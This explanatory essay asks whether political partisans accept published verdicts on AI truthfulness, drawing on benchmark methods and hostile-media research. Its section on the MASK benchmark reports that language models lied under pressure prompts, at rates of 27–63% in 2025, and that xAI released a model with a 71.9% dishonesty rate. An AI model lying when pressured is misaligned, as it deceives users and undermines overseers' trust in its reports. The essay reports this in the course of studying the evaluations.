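# Will partisans accept verdicts that an AI system is truthful?

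## What a truthfulness verdict on an AI system is, and what accepting it means

A truthfulness evaluation scores an AI system on how often its statements are true. The makers write questions, decide in advance which answers count as correct, put the questions to the system and publish the result. That result is a verdict, which is a published judgment that a claim, an answer or a whole AI system is true, false, truthful or untruthful. The judge is whoever issues the verdict, and may be a fact-checker, a panel, a rating company, another AI system or a government body.

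Partisans, people firmly attached to a party or to one side of a political dispute, often see slant in news coverage that outsiders think neutral. They may see it in verdicts on AI too. Some people propose honesty standards, meaning rules or certifications that would require AI systems to be honest, truthful or both. Any such standard needs a judge whom political opponents can accept. Most of the relevant research is American and deals with single claims or answers. Hardly anyone has tested how partisans respond to a verdict on a whole AI system.

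### From questions to a published score

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark, a standard test for comparing AI systems, run by the rating company Artificial Analysis. It is a convenient example because the company has published each step.

To choose their questions, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) first picked 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. They explain in *AA-Omniscience* that they chose these fields because they matter economically, already use language models (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) and depend on precise facts. A program running on OpenAI's GPT-5 then drew questions from sources the researchers consider authoritative, and revised or discarded any that were ambiguous or too easy. The first version had 6,000 questions. One is about the heating value of coal coke, and another is about which county contained the farm at issue in a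 1963 Arkansas court case.

The answer key gives one short reference answer for each question. The model under test has no web search and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. A second AI model, the grader, compares each reply with the key. The key's answer to the coke question is 24.8 million Btu per short ton, so the grader should mark "24.8" as correct, "25" as partially correct, "28.0" as incorrect, and a statement of uncertainty as not attempted. Jackson and colleagues used Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because its grades were closer to human grades than those of three other models.

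The grades then go into a formula:

Score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ (all questions)

A score of 100 means every answer was right, and −100 means every answer was wrong. A model scores zero if it gets as many answers right as wrong, or if it declines every question. A model that declined every question would have placed fourth among the 36 models in the 2025 ranking.

The published claim comes last. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the most correct answers, 68%, but the score subtracts the percentage wrong from the percentage correct, so a 46 implies that it got about 22% wrong. Carbon's published figures work out at roughly 59% right and 5% wrong, with the rest declined or only partly correct. Which of the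 two is more truthful depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than a missing one. Jackson and colleagues mention a possible revision that would deduct half a point per error instead of a full point. The two models would then score about the same.

Other choices also change the verdict. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, and most scores fell although the models had not changed. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page describes another factual test of 1,000 questions, on which the research group gives models the opposite instruction, to guess because wrong answers are not penalized. When Epoch AI added that line in August 2026, the share of questions that models declined fell from 15% on average to under 1%. Artificial Analysis gives a system credit for caution while Epoch AI does not, and both results can circulate as measures of factual accuracy.

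### Tests of honesty

Truthfulness means saying what is true, whereas honesty means saying what one believes. A person who sincerely repeats an error is honest but untruthful, and checking their answers against an answer key isn't enough to distinguish them from a liar.

Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test to separate the two. They define lying as making a statement that differs from one's belief, intending the receiver to take it as true. Each item concerns a checkable proposition, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The testers present the model with a "pressure prompt", a situation that gives it a reason to state something false. Separately, for most items, they ask about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and for yes-or-no propositions they add two related questions. An AI judge works out which version of the proposition each reply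 commits to. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief; if not, the model has no belief for the purposes of the test. A program then compares the statement under pressure with the belief and counts a mismatch as a lie.

The honesty score therefore does not depend on an answer key the way a truthfulness score does. The makers use their key for a separate accuracy score, which compares the model's belief with the facts. In early 2025, across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were clearly more accurate but, if anything, less honest. Lie rates among ten prominent models ranged from about 27% to 63%. Honesty scores have risen a great deal since then, and the top scores on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard are now about 96% on the private 500-item version.

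That figure is the share of items on which the model did not lie, so evasive replies count in its favour, and so do items on which it had no stable belief. Scale Labs puts these at roughly 25 to 35% of responses. The AI judge is also fallible. On 150 examples that Ren and colleagues labelled by hand, the automated result agreed with theirs 86.4% of the time. Whether language models have beliefs at all remains disputed, and Ren and colleagues base their case on the consistency of responses. Still, a partisan who rejects the answer key on some political matter could in principle accept that a system is honest while thinking it sincerely wrong.

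### Claim, answer, system

A verdict on a claim has the narrowest object: the US poverty rate in 2020 was 11.4%, true or false. A model's answer is a larger thing. It usually contains several claims, along with an order, a tone, and decisions about what to leave out, so that every sentence may be true and the whole still mislead. (MASK counts only stated falsehoods and leaves omissions aside.)

A verdict on a whole system generalises from a chosen set of questions to everything the system might say to anyone. Someone who wants to know whether a chatbot is reliable on immigration learns little from its record on coal coke, even if every grade was sound. A partisan can thus accept every grade and still reject the verdict on the system. She could also reject some grades but accept the ranking of competing models, because if they all gave the same answers to the questions she disputes, correcting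 the key would change all their scores equally. Findings about how people react to a fact-check of one claim may therefore not predict whether they will accept or reject a system score.

### What it means to accept a verdict

Accepting a verdict can mean believing it, which is to think that the system is about as accurate as its score. It can also mean considering the verdict fair. Fairness and belief are separate, because a reader may think that a badly slanted test happened to reach the right result, or that an even-handed one reached the wrong result. A third meaning is trusting the judge, which is to expect that the next verdict, on a question the reader has not examined, will also be sound.

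People can also act on a verdict by using, buying or withdrawing the system, but what they do can easily differ from what they believe. In 2025 the AI company xAI made a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK a condition for releasing its models. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, the company announced within a week of publishing that rule that it had released a coding model with a rate of 71.9%. xAI did not dispute the verdict, since it reported the figure itself and argued only that the result raised no serious concern for a coding tool.

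Finally, someone may accept the judge's right to decide while disliking the decision, as the losing side in a lawsuit often does. This is perceived legitimacy, which differs from normative legitimacy, or whether the judge actually has that right. For a public standard, perceived legitimacy may matter more than belief in the verdicts, because a rule can work among people who think it is sometimes misapplied. A survey question about trust does not measure perceived legitimacy.

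### Where a partisan can object

The choice of questions is the first point at which a verdict can become lopsided. Epoch AI classes 18% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified as political, while AA-Omniscience took its topics from economically important fields. Neither choice is partisan on its face. But a test made up largely of questions about one party's scandals could produce a lopsided verdict even with a flawless answer key, if the model were particularly strong or weak on those questions.

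The answer key is the more obvious target. One part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) required that Wikipedia explicitly support every answer, because models have probably seen Wikipedia in training. A reader who thinks Wikipedia is slanted will still doubt the whole key without checking any of it. Keys also contain errors. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) revised an older OpenAI test and, after comparing conflicting sources, removed 145 of the 1,218 remaining questions. It also allowed a margin of error for numerical answers. The old key gave the number of United Nations volunteers serving in 2019 as 8,282, and a reply of 8,333 went from incorrect to correct. With these margins, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro on the same 1,073 questions rose from 56.5 to 58.4. These decisions were not political, but a hostile reader could fairly point out that people at Google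 made them and that a Google model then ranked first.

Graders attract similar suspicion. Jackson and colleagues concede that relying on GPT-5 to write questions might favour models of the same family, and they had a Google model grade a field that included Google models. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a different test, of office work, that uses a panel of three AI judges from rival companies to reduce this bias. A grader has far more room for bias when it assesses three paragraphs on abortion law than when it compares two dates.

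The deepest objection to a truthfulness verdict is that the test's makers have treated a question of value as one of fact. Most test makers try to avoid this. Ren and colleagues excluded items whose answer is subjective or widely debated, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) used only questions with exactly one correct answer that stays the same over time. The difficult cases are questions that look factual but are only partly so. "Did the stimulus work?" depends partly on what happened to jobs and prices, and partly on what one wanted the stimulus to do. Marking "yes" as the correct answer settles both parts. Some AI companies instead test for even-handedness, which means treating opposing political views alike in tone, depth and willingness to answer, but a system can pass that test and still get facts wrong.

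### One score, two readers

Suppose that a model takes a test of 100 questions with two options each and matches the answer key on 92. A left-wing reader thinks 12 of the key's answers are wrong, and the model gave 11 of those 12. Because each question has only two options, she counts the other option as correct, so the 11 matches become errors and the one miss becomes a correct answer. By her key the model scores 92 − 11 + 1 = 82. A right-wing reader disputes a different 12 answers, of which the model also gave 11, so by his key it scores 82 too.

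Both have marked the model down by ten points and agree on the new score, but she thinks the key leans right and he thinks it leans left. This is the hostile media effect, the tendency of opposing partisans to see the same coverage as biased against their own side. Christen, Kannaovakun and Gunther (2002) found it among supporters of both sides in a 1997 strike at the delivery company UPS.

Other patterns appear if the readers dispute different things. Both might think that the key leans left, but he rejects 12 answers for that reason and she rejects only three of those 12, all three of which the model had matched. He then gets a score of 82 and she gets 89. This is a relative hostile media effect: the two sides agree on the direction of the lean, but the side that the material leans against sees a stronger one. *Partisan Differences in Opinionated News Perceptions* reports evidence of this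 effect from three experiments with opinionated news. If she rejects the same 12 answers as he does, for the same reason, they also agree on the size of the lean, and the pattern is simply an agreed slant. If she thinks the key is fair and he does not, the pattern is one-sided distrust.

| Pattern | Left-wing reader | Right-wing reader |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile media effect | 82, key leans right | 82, key leans left |
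| Relative hostile media effect | 89, key leans left | 82, key leans left |
| Agreed slant | 82, key leans left | 82, key leans left |
| One-sided distrust | 92, key is fair | 82, key leans left |

The first and third rows contain the same numbers, so asking people only how accurate the model is, or whether the test was biased, would not distinguish them. A survey would also need to ask about the direction of the bias. The numbers don't establish who is right about the disputed answers either, and one reader may have found 12 real mistakes.

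The two patterns also require different fixes. Under an agreed slant, the makers can correct the 12 answers and satisfy both readers. Under a hostile media effect, changing the key to suit her would increase the number of answers he disputes from 12 to 24. The makers could instead drop all 24 contested questions. The model would then match 70 of the remaining 76, again 92%. Both readers would accept that figure, but it would no longer cover any question on which they disagree.

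## Hostile media experiments: opposing partisans judge the same coverage

Psychologists have put real partisans in much the same position as the two invented readers with rival answer keys, by showing both sides identical news coverage and asking which way it leans. The idea came partly from letters to *Time* magazine about its 1980 profile of Ronald Reagan, who was then running for US president. One reader called the profile a "slick hatchet job", and another asked why the editors hadn't simply endorsed him. *The Hostile Media Phenomenon* (Vallone, Ross and Lepper, 1985) quotes both letters but does not treat such complaints as good evidence, because partisans may complain to put pressure on editors, and readers who are content with the coverage rarely write at all.

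The researchers' first attempts gave mixed results. Three days before the 1980 election they telephoned voters, and 66% of the 160 who responded said that the media had generally been fair and impartial. Among those who did see partiality, 89% thought it ran against their own candidate, but they were a minority, and they may have had different coverage in mind. After the election the researchers therefore gave Carter and Reagan supporters particular articles to rate. They found no general tendency to see hostile bias, though few of these people felt strongly about either candidate and the contest was already over.

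### The Beirut massacre study

The researchers looked for an issue with fiercer partisans. In September 1982, just after Israeli troops had moved into West Beirut, Lebanese Christian militiamen massacred civilians in the refugee camps of Sabra and Shatila. Within six weeks, Vallone and colleagues had recruited 144 Stanford students, some of them through pro-Israeli and pro-Arab student associations. Sixty-eight called themselves generally pro-Israeli, 27 generally pro-Arab, and 49 mixed or neutral. At the start, the pro-Israeli students on average assigned Israel 22% of the responsibility for the massacre, and the pro-Arab students 57%. Everyone watched the same 36 minutes of network news, mostly in groups that mixed the two sides, and then answered questions about it.

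| Students' average answers | Pro-Israeli | Neutral | Pro-Arab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of Israel (1 = biased against, 5 = fair, 9 = biased in favour) | 2.9 | 3.8 | 6.7 |
| Share of references to Israel that were favourable | 16% | 19% | 42% |
| Share of references to Israel that were unfavourable | 57% | 54% | 26% |
| Share of neutral viewers who would become more negative towards Israel | 68% | 65% | 37% |
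| Editors' personal views (1 = anti-Israel, 9 = pro-Israel) | 3.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

The pro-Israeli students thought the programmes were biased against Israel, and the pro-Arab students thought they were biased in its favour. Pro-Arab students said the programmes excused Israel for actions they would have condemned in another country, while pro-Israeli students said the programmes blamed Israel for actions they would have excused in another country. Each side also inferred that the editors' personal views were the opposite of its own.

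On every measure, the neutral students' answers were closer to those of the pro-Israeli students than to those of the pro-Arab students, and on the last four rows of the table the difference between the neutral and pro-Israeli students was not statistically significant. Vallone and colleagues advise against concluding from this that the pro-Israeli students saw the programmes more or less accurately and that only the pro-Arab students misjudged them. American opinion generally favoured Israel, so students who called themselves neutral may have leaned that way without realising it. Only the neutral students who knew little about the conflict thought the coverage anti-Israeli; the better-informed ones came out midway between the two camps. The researchers had no independent measure of fairness, and they leave open whether one side's complaint was correct. Anyone who wanted a panel of neutral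 citizens to settle whether a verdict on an AI system is slanted would face the same difficulty, because the panel may itself lean to one side.

### Different standards and different perceptions

Vallone and colleagues propose two ways in which the same programme can seem unfair to both sides. In the first, the sides agree about what the programme contained but hold it to different standards. If one viewer believes the truth is nearly black and another believes it is nearly white, both will think a grey programme is unfair, although neither has misperceived it. In the second, the sides disagree about what the programme contained, and one remembers it as mostly black while the other remembers it as mostly white.

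The counts of references are evidence that the two sides perceived the programmes differently, because the students were supposedly counting the same thing. The predictions about neutral viewers are also evidence of this. Partisans would presumably like to believe that an open-minded stranger would end up agreeing with them, yet each group expected the programmes to turn strangers against its side. To find out whether the two sides also applied different standards, the researchers adjusted statistically for how favourable each student thought the content was. The sides still differed sharply over how biased it was, so different standards seem to have mattered too. The experiment couldn't establish why the perceptions diverged. Students may have paid more attention when a programme criticised their own side, or remembered the criticism better because it annoyed them.

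Within both camps, the students who rated their own knowledge of the conflict higher saw more bias against their side (correlations of about 0.3 among the pro-Israeli students and 0.4 among the pro-Arab ones). These students also tended to care more about the conflict, so the effects of knowledge and concern are hard to separate, although self-rated knowledge was the better predictor. Vallone and colleagues had also meant to measure knowledge objectively with a 16-question quiz, but they set it aside because disputes over the facts made the scoring questionable.

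Litovsky (2021), in *(Mis)perception of bias in print media*, reports that later research on the dispute over genetically modified food favoured categorisation over memory as the explanation for these opposing perceptions. Partisans on both sides recall the same passages, but each side classes more of them as hostile to itself. For instance, a supporter and an opponent of the technology might both remember a sentence saying that long-term trials were still under way, and each might count it as a point for the other side. If this explanation is right, giving people the full text won't necessarily bring them to agree.

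Litovsky's own experiment suggests that the text still makes some difference. She gave 102 people recruited online a *New York Times* report on a knife attack against Israelis, without naming the newspaper. One group first rated eight features for bias, such as the headline, word choice and omissions, with the article in front of them. The other group first rated the article as a whole, without being able to look back at it. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average was 3.1 for the features and 4.6 for the whole. People who gave the overall rating first then found more bias in the features (3.9) than those who had started with the features, but starting with the features did not significantly lower the overall rating. The groups differed both in how specific their first questions were and in whether they had the text to hand, so the two effects cannot be separated. Only 37 participants took a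 side, most of them without much conviction, and the hostile media effect barely appeared, so the result concerns suspicion of bias in general more than partisan suspicion.

### Commitment and membership

That weak result fits the failed pilots of 1980 and one finding from the UPS strike study. Christen and colleagues had written an article that gave the company and the Teamsters union about equal space. On scales from −5 to 5, the 84 UPS managers who replied rated its bias towards the union at 1.2, and the 51 union members rated its bias towards the company at 1.1. Neutral students gave ratings close to zero on both scales. Students who sympathised with one side but belonged to neither organisation tended, if anything, to think the article favoured their own side, although the differences were not statistically significant.

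Christen and colleagues infer that membership in an organisation involved in the dispute is enough to produce the effect, while strong opinions alone may not be. They cite an earlier study of the abortion debate by Giner-Sorolla and Chaiken, who sorted students by attitude alone and got weak and inconsistent results. Attachment to a political party can evidently act like union membership, though, because ordinary American voters have shown related effects in more recent experiments, at least close to an election or on subjects the parties were already fighting over.

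### The audience and the source

Partisans can see the same text as hostile or harmless depending on who they think will read it. UW-Madison College of Agricultural and Life Sciences' *Hostile media or fair and balanced reporting?* describes an experiment by Gunther and Schmitt in which researchers who favoured genetically modified food and members of a food cooperative that opposed it read the same text. When the text appeared to come from a national newspaper, each camp thought it slanted towards the other. When it appeared to be a student's essay, the perceived hostility disappeared, and on some measures partisans thought the essay favoured their own view. According to Litovsky, a follow-up varied the author and the audience separately and found that either a student author or a small readership was enough to remove the effect.

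The usual explanation is that partisans worry that other people will be swayed. An essay that only a teacher will read can do no damage, but a national newspaper might mislead thousands of undecided readers, so partisans scrutinise it for anything harmful to their side. This worry may be misplaced, since Christen and colleagues report that the Beirut footage did not change nonpartisan students' attitudes towards either Israel or the Palestine Liberation Organization when Richard Perloff showed it to them.

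Their own results also complicate the explanation. The union members thought the article favoured UPS, yet on average they estimated that 69% of Americans supported the strike. A Gallup poll had put the figure at 55%, so the members evidently did not think a hostile press had turned the public against them. Christen and colleagues think partisans mostly assume that other people share their opinions, and that this assumption outweighs any influence they attribute to the press.

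The outlet named on a story matters too. In *Hostile media perception affects news bias, but not news sharing intentions*, Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz (2022) ran two experiments in the summer of 2020, after registering their hypotheses and analysis plan. They randomly assigned each participant to read a short, neutrally worded report under the name of either CNN or Fox News. The reports described real events that both outlets had covered. In the first experiment, 817 Americans read that a police officer had either killed a civilian or saved someone's life. In the second, 819 read about people either protesting against social-distancing orders or complying with them. Two or three weeks earlier, participants had stated their politics, their opinion of each outlet and their attitudes to the police or to distancing, so the researchers could adjust for these.

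For three of the four stories, the outlet's name changed how biased the report seemed, in the direction the reader's politics would predict. The effect was largest for the story about protests. Conservatives thought the CNN version was more biased, liberals thought the Fox version was, and the gap in perceived bias between the two versions changed by about 1.4 points on a scale from 0 to 4 from the most liberal readers to the most conservative. For the story about a police killing, perceived bias rose with conservatism when the story carried CNN's name but hardly varied with politics when it carried Fox's. For the story about an officer saving a life, the outlet's name made no significant difference, probably because there was little in the story to argue about.

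Lo Iacono and Dores Cruz measured bias with eight items, including whether the coverage was fair, accurate, balanced and trustworthy. None of the items covered which side the story favoured, so the results show that partisans find an account less credible when it comes from the other side's outlet, but not that they see it as slanted against them. The researchers also asked how willing people were to share the story on social media. The outlet's name had no significant effect on this for three stories and a weak effect for the fourth. People who thought a report biased because of its source still said they were about as willing to share it.

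Perryman, Foley and Wagner (2020), in *Is Bad News Biased?*, cite Reid's 2012 work among studies in which experimenters varied the source or slanted the story. In these studies the side that lost out saw substantially more bias than the side that benefited, even when both agreed about which way the story leaned. Kaufhold (2024) tried to separate the outlet from its content, using material from Fox News and MSNBC and a panel of 1,332 Americans, most of them Democrats or Republicans. Partisans found the other side's content hostile but not the outlets themselves. This result is in tension with the CNN and Fox experiments, in which only the outlet's name changed and the words stayed the same. Perhaps a distrusted name matters mainly because it changes how people read the content that appears under it.

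### News that really does favour one side

The early experimenters tried to find or write balanced coverage, because partisans who complained about slanted coverage might be right. According to Krismer (2020), in *The Hostile Media Effect*, Gunther, Christen, Liebhart and Chia introduced the relative hostile media effect in 2001 to deal with coverage that does lean. Their subject was the use of primates in laboratory research. Researchers who look for a relative effect do not first have to certify that a text is neutral, which is impossible on many subjects.

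Perryman and colleagues tested something closer to a verdict, because they varied the reported fact and kept the reporting neutral. In the week before the 2016 US presidential election, they gave 863 people who planned to vote for Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump a short article about a new poll in a closely fought state. The article was written in a plain news style and attributed to Reuters, a news agency with a nonpartisan reputation. Clinton led by five points in one version, Trump led by five in another, and the headline described a tie in the third. Readers then rated how biased the article was against their own candidate, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (very).

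Of those who read that their candidate was behind, 69% saw at least some bias, compared with 44% of those who read that their candidate was level or ahead. Trump voters' average bias rating rose from 0.72 when he led to 1.16 when the race was tied and 1.76 when he trailed. The averages for Clinton voters were 0.92, 1.04 and 1.56. Among them, only the increase from tied to trailing was statistically significant. Both groups thus reacted to unwelcome numbers in much the same way, by rating the article as more biased.

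The overall level of suspicion in this experiment is less informative than the differences between versions of the article. Readers could report bias only against their own candidate, not in that candidate's favour, so any careless or uncertain answer above zero counted as perceived hostility. The differences are more reliable because everyone answered the same question and the articles were randomly assigned. It is unclear what readers meant by "biased". Perryman and colleagues suggest that some may have accepted the numbers but objected to Reuters' decision to report that poll when others were available. Partisans could similarly object to the choice of questions in a truthfulness evaluation.

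### The size of the effect

By 2015 Perloff could review three decades of research in which scores of experiments and surveys had extended the Stanford finding. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies statistically, put a number on the effect. The more recent is Krismer's, a master's thesis at the University of Vienna with a preregistered design. It covers 46 results from 23 experiments in which two opposing groups judged the same material on a scale that showed which side it favoured. The measure is

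g = (average rating on one side − average rating on the other) ÷ standard deviation of the ratings

with a small correction for sample size. The Beirut students' averages were 3.8 points apart, and their g was 2.24, which implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points.

Across all the experiments, Krismer found an average g of 0.67, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.42 to 0.93. If ratings follow a bell curve, the average partisan on one side gives a higher rating than about three quarters of the other side. With complete agreement, it would be half. This measures how far apart the two sides are, not which of them has misjudged the material. An older meta-analysis by Hansen and Kim (2011) pooled 34 studies and found a correlation of 0.296, which converts to a difference of about 0.62 standard deviations. Krismer criticises its statistical methods and its mixing of experiments with general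 surveys. The two estimates are close, but they are not independent because 12 of the studies appear in both.

Individual results vary widely around the average, from −0.49, where partisans thought the material favored their own side, to the Beirut figure of 2.24. Differences between studies account for about 80% of the total variation. The UPS study produced 1.31 and 1.46. The student-essay experiment produced 0.81 and 0.12, and the higher figure is presumably for the newspaper version.

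This range has been hard to explain. Hansen and Kim found a larger effect among people who were more involved in the issue, and no other factor they tested made a significant difference. Krismer, who sorted participants by a different rule, found no significant difference for involvement, but 34 of the 46 results came from strongly partisan samples, which left few others to compare them with. The average effect was about 0.30 for material that seemed to reach few people and 0.71 for material that seemed to reach many. This agrees with the essay experiment, but the difference narrowly missed significance after Krismer corrected for the number of tests. The effect averaged 0.79 when the two sides saw opposite slants and 0.53 when they agreed on the direction, but this difference was not significant either.

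Year of publication was the only factor that passed Krismer's tests, with effects shrinking by about 0.06 a year. Much of that trend probably comes from the Beirut experiment, which found the largest effect and is the only study in the set from before 2001. Krismer also checked for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print striking results and leave out dull ones, and found no sign of it.

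### From coverage to verdicts

Vallone and colleagues suggest that their analysis extends beyond the press, and that sports fans, quarrelling spouses, and unions and managements will see hostility in even the most impartial referee, counsellor or arbitrator. A judge of AI truthfulness has roughly the same role, since it claims to stand outside the dispute, and it usually publishes for a large audience. A leaderboard that journalists quote has a reach closer to that of a national newspaper than a student essay. If people think a high score will lead others to believe whatever a chatbot tells them about immigration, they have the same motive to scrutinise the score as partisans have to scrutinise the evening news. And if the name of a news outlet can change how biased an identical report seems, the name of a rating company or government body may do the same for an identical score.

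How partisans react depends largely on whether they care about the subject. A reader looking at a model's score on coal coke and Arkansas court cases is like the people who rated campaign articles after the campaign had ended. The Beirut study is a better guide to reactions to a test about abortion, policing or a party's record in office, or to the score of a system that a politician has already attacked.

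The idea of different standards only partly applies here. A news report can displease both sides by presenting a mixed picture, but a verdict on a single disputed claim has to call it true or false, and the side it favours has little reason to complain. Single verdicts should therefore produce one-sided distrust, or the milder asymmetry of the poll experiment. Opposite complaints about the same judge become more likely as verdicts accumulate and each side receives some that went against it. A score for a whole AI system summarises hundreds of such verdicts, so it may well attract complaints from both sides. This is a prediction from experiments in which participants judged news articles and broadcasts, not an AI system's score.

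Balance also means something different for a test of truth. In the UPS study, Christen and colleagues could balance their article by giving the company and the union similar space and letting each speak first equally often, but the makers of an answer key cannot do that. If one party's supporters are wrong about eight of ten disputed facts, an accurate key will contradict them eight times, and a key that contradicted each side five times would be inaccurate. Two opposite complaints about the balanced UPS article could not both be right. When a party complains about eight adverse verdicts out of ten, the judge may be slanted or the party may have been wrong eight times. Readers can't tell which from the count alone, or whether the party's suspicion is reasonable.

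A score published alone, such as 54, contains no hostile references for readers to recall, so they can only form an overall impression. Readers in Litovsky's study reported more bias when they judged the whole from memory than when they examined the parts. This is a modest argument for publishing the questions and answer key with the score. But publication would mostly help people who look closely, and in the Beirut study, the students who thought they knew the most about the conflict were also the most certain that the coverage was against them.

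## When distrusting the judge is a reasonable inference

A partisan who receives an unwelcome verdict can change her mind about the claim, the judge, or both. Blaming the judge is sometimes an excuse, but it can also be reasonable, because a surprising result is evidence about how reliable its source is. Someone whose bathroom scale shows a loss of ten kilos overnight, for example, has good reason to suspect the scale.

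### One unwelcome verdict

Bayes' rule sets out how far a person should change her mind. She takes the probability she gave an explanation beforehand, multiplies it by the probability of the evidence if that explanation is correct, and divides by the overall probability of the evidence. For an explanation H and evidence E:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ P(E)

Suppose that a claim favours the other camp, and a reader gives it a 10% chance of being true. She thinks there is an 80% chance that the judge is fair, which here means right 90% of the time. She gives a 20% chance that the judge is slanted, and so calls claims favouring that camp true 95% of the time, whatever the facts. The judge says "true". This could have happened in four ways:

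| Judge | Claim | Probability, with the verdict "true" |
|---|---|---|
| Fair | True | 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.072 |
| Fair | False | 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.072 |
| Slanted | True | 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.019 |
| Slanted | False | 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.171 |

The four rows add up to 0.334, which is P(E). The two rows with a slanted judge make up 0.190 of that, so her suspicion rises from 20% to about 57%. The two rows in which the claim is true make up 0.091, so her belief in the claim rises too, from 10% to about 27%.

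Her suspicion of the judge has nearly tripled without any mistake on her part. Given what she believes about the claim, a fair judge would call it true only 18% of the time, so a slanted judge is about five times as likely to produce this verdict. Yet she should still become more confident that the claim is true. If the judge is fair, the claim now has a 50% chance of being true; if the judge is slanted, she has learned nothing about the claim and the chance is still 10%. Her 27% is the average of the two, weighted by how likely she now thinks each kind of judge is. She would be wrong to ignore the verdict and stay at 10% just because the judge is probably slanted. So people who are partly persuaded by a verdict they distrust are not necessarily confused.

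An opponent who starts with the same 20% suspicion of the judge, but 90% belief in the claim, ends with about 22% suspicion and about 97% belief. The verdict mostly confirms what he already believed. The result looks much like one-sided distrust, although both readers followed the same rule.

### After a second verdict

Now let the judge rule on another claim that favours the opponent's camp. The reader again gives it 10% and the opponent 90%.

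| Verdicts so far | Reader's suspicion | Reader's belief in first claim | Opponent's suspicion | Opponent's belief in first claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| "True" | 57% | 27% | 22% | 97% |
| "True", then "false" | 7% | 47% | 7% | 98% |
| "True", then "true" | 87% | 15% | 25% | 97% |

A single ruling against the other camp reduces the reader's suspicion that the judge favours that camp to about 7%, well below where it started, because such a judge would hardly ever issue that ruling. She also finds the earlier verdict more convincing, so her belief in the first claim rises to 47%, although she has learned nothing new about that claim. The two readers now agree about the judge, and the gap between their beliefs has narrowed from 80 points to 51.

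If the judge instead rules for the same camp twice, the reader's suspicion reaches 87% and her belief in the first claim drops back to 15%. The gap between the readers is then about 82 points, slightly wider than before either verdict.

Rulings against both camps therefore matter even to a reader who cares only about the truth, because they are evidence of fairness that a slanted judge would find hard to fake. With these numbers, though, one friendly ruling outweighs one hostile ruling but not two. If a judge rules for the other camp on eight claims out of ten, and the reader gave that camp a 10% chance of being right on each, her suspicion that the judge is slanted passes 99%, even if every ruling was correct. She can apply Bayes' rule correctly and still condemn an accurate judge if her starting beliefs are badly wrong.

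A score for a whole AI system gives her even less evidence about whether the judge is fair. If she already thinks a chatbot is inaccurate and favours the other camp, a high score is a single verdict she disagrees with, and she sees no verdicts she agrees with to weigh against it. She might find some among the individual grades behind the score, or in low scores for rival systems she distrusts.

The same reasoning can produce a hostile media effect if slanted judges still respond somewhat to the facts. Suppose such a judge is right 99% of the time when the truth suits its side and 50% of the time when it doesn't, and that the reader and her opponent both start with a 10% suspicion of a slant in each direction. After one verdict of "true" and one of "false", the reader's suspicion of a slant is about 17% towards her opponent's camp and about 4% towards her own. Her opponent's figures are the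 reverse. Each thinks the judge has made one error, but they disagree about which verdict was wrong. Opposite accusations against the same judge therefore don't prove that anyone has reasoned badly.

### Trust that follows opinion

If people trust sources that agree with them, sources have a reason to agree. *Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2005) uses this idea to explain slanted news. Consumers who are unsure how good an outlet is will think better of it when its reports match what they expected, so an outlet that wants a reputation for quality shades its reports towards its customers' beliefs. This can leave everyone worse off, including the customers. The model predicts less bias when consumers get independent evidence of the truth, and competition between separately owned outlets can also reduce it. A company that rates AI systems mainly for one camp would have a similar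 incentive to slant its ratings. Slanting them would be harder if its test included questions that events soon settle, such as next month's unemployment figure.

The worked example took the reader's 10% as given. In *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024) ask what happens when a person's judgment is slightly biased and she doesn't know it. In their model, people face a long series of factual questions, such as how well masks work and how much election fraud occurs. They never learn the true answers, so they decide whom to trust by comparing each source's reports with their own conclusions, which they assume are noisy but unbiased.

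Small biases can then grow into large differences in trust, and the less a person knows for herself, the smaller the bias needed to mislead her. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman's conclusions have a correlation of only 0.10 with the truth and 0.05 with her party's line. An impartial source whose reports have a correlation of 0.40 with the truth will have a correlation of 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.04 with her conclusions. A source that knows nothing and repeats the party line will have a correlation of 0.05 with them, so she will trust it more.

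Gentzkow and colleagues find that people in this position can also become overconfident in their own reasoning, and that hearing from politically diverse sources may not help and can make things worse. When everyone relies on the same unbiased source, disagreement generally stays small even though the people are biased, but it can become large once biased sources are also available. This gives some support to the idea of a shared judge of AI truthfulness, but only if partisans have no rival judge that shares their views, and with a free press they usually will have one.

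### The case for motivated reasoning

All these people follow Bayes' rule, even when they start from bad assumptions. Many psychologists think real partisans do something worse and judge evidence by whether they like its conclusion. For the classic experiment, *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) surveyed 151 people and chose 24 firm supporters and 24 firm opponents of the death penalty. Each read about two invented studies, one finding that the penalty deters murder and one finding that it doesn't. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study 1.5 and the other −1.6. Opponents rated them −2.1 and −0.3. When Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the experiment online with 118 people in 2014, the gaps were about the same size.

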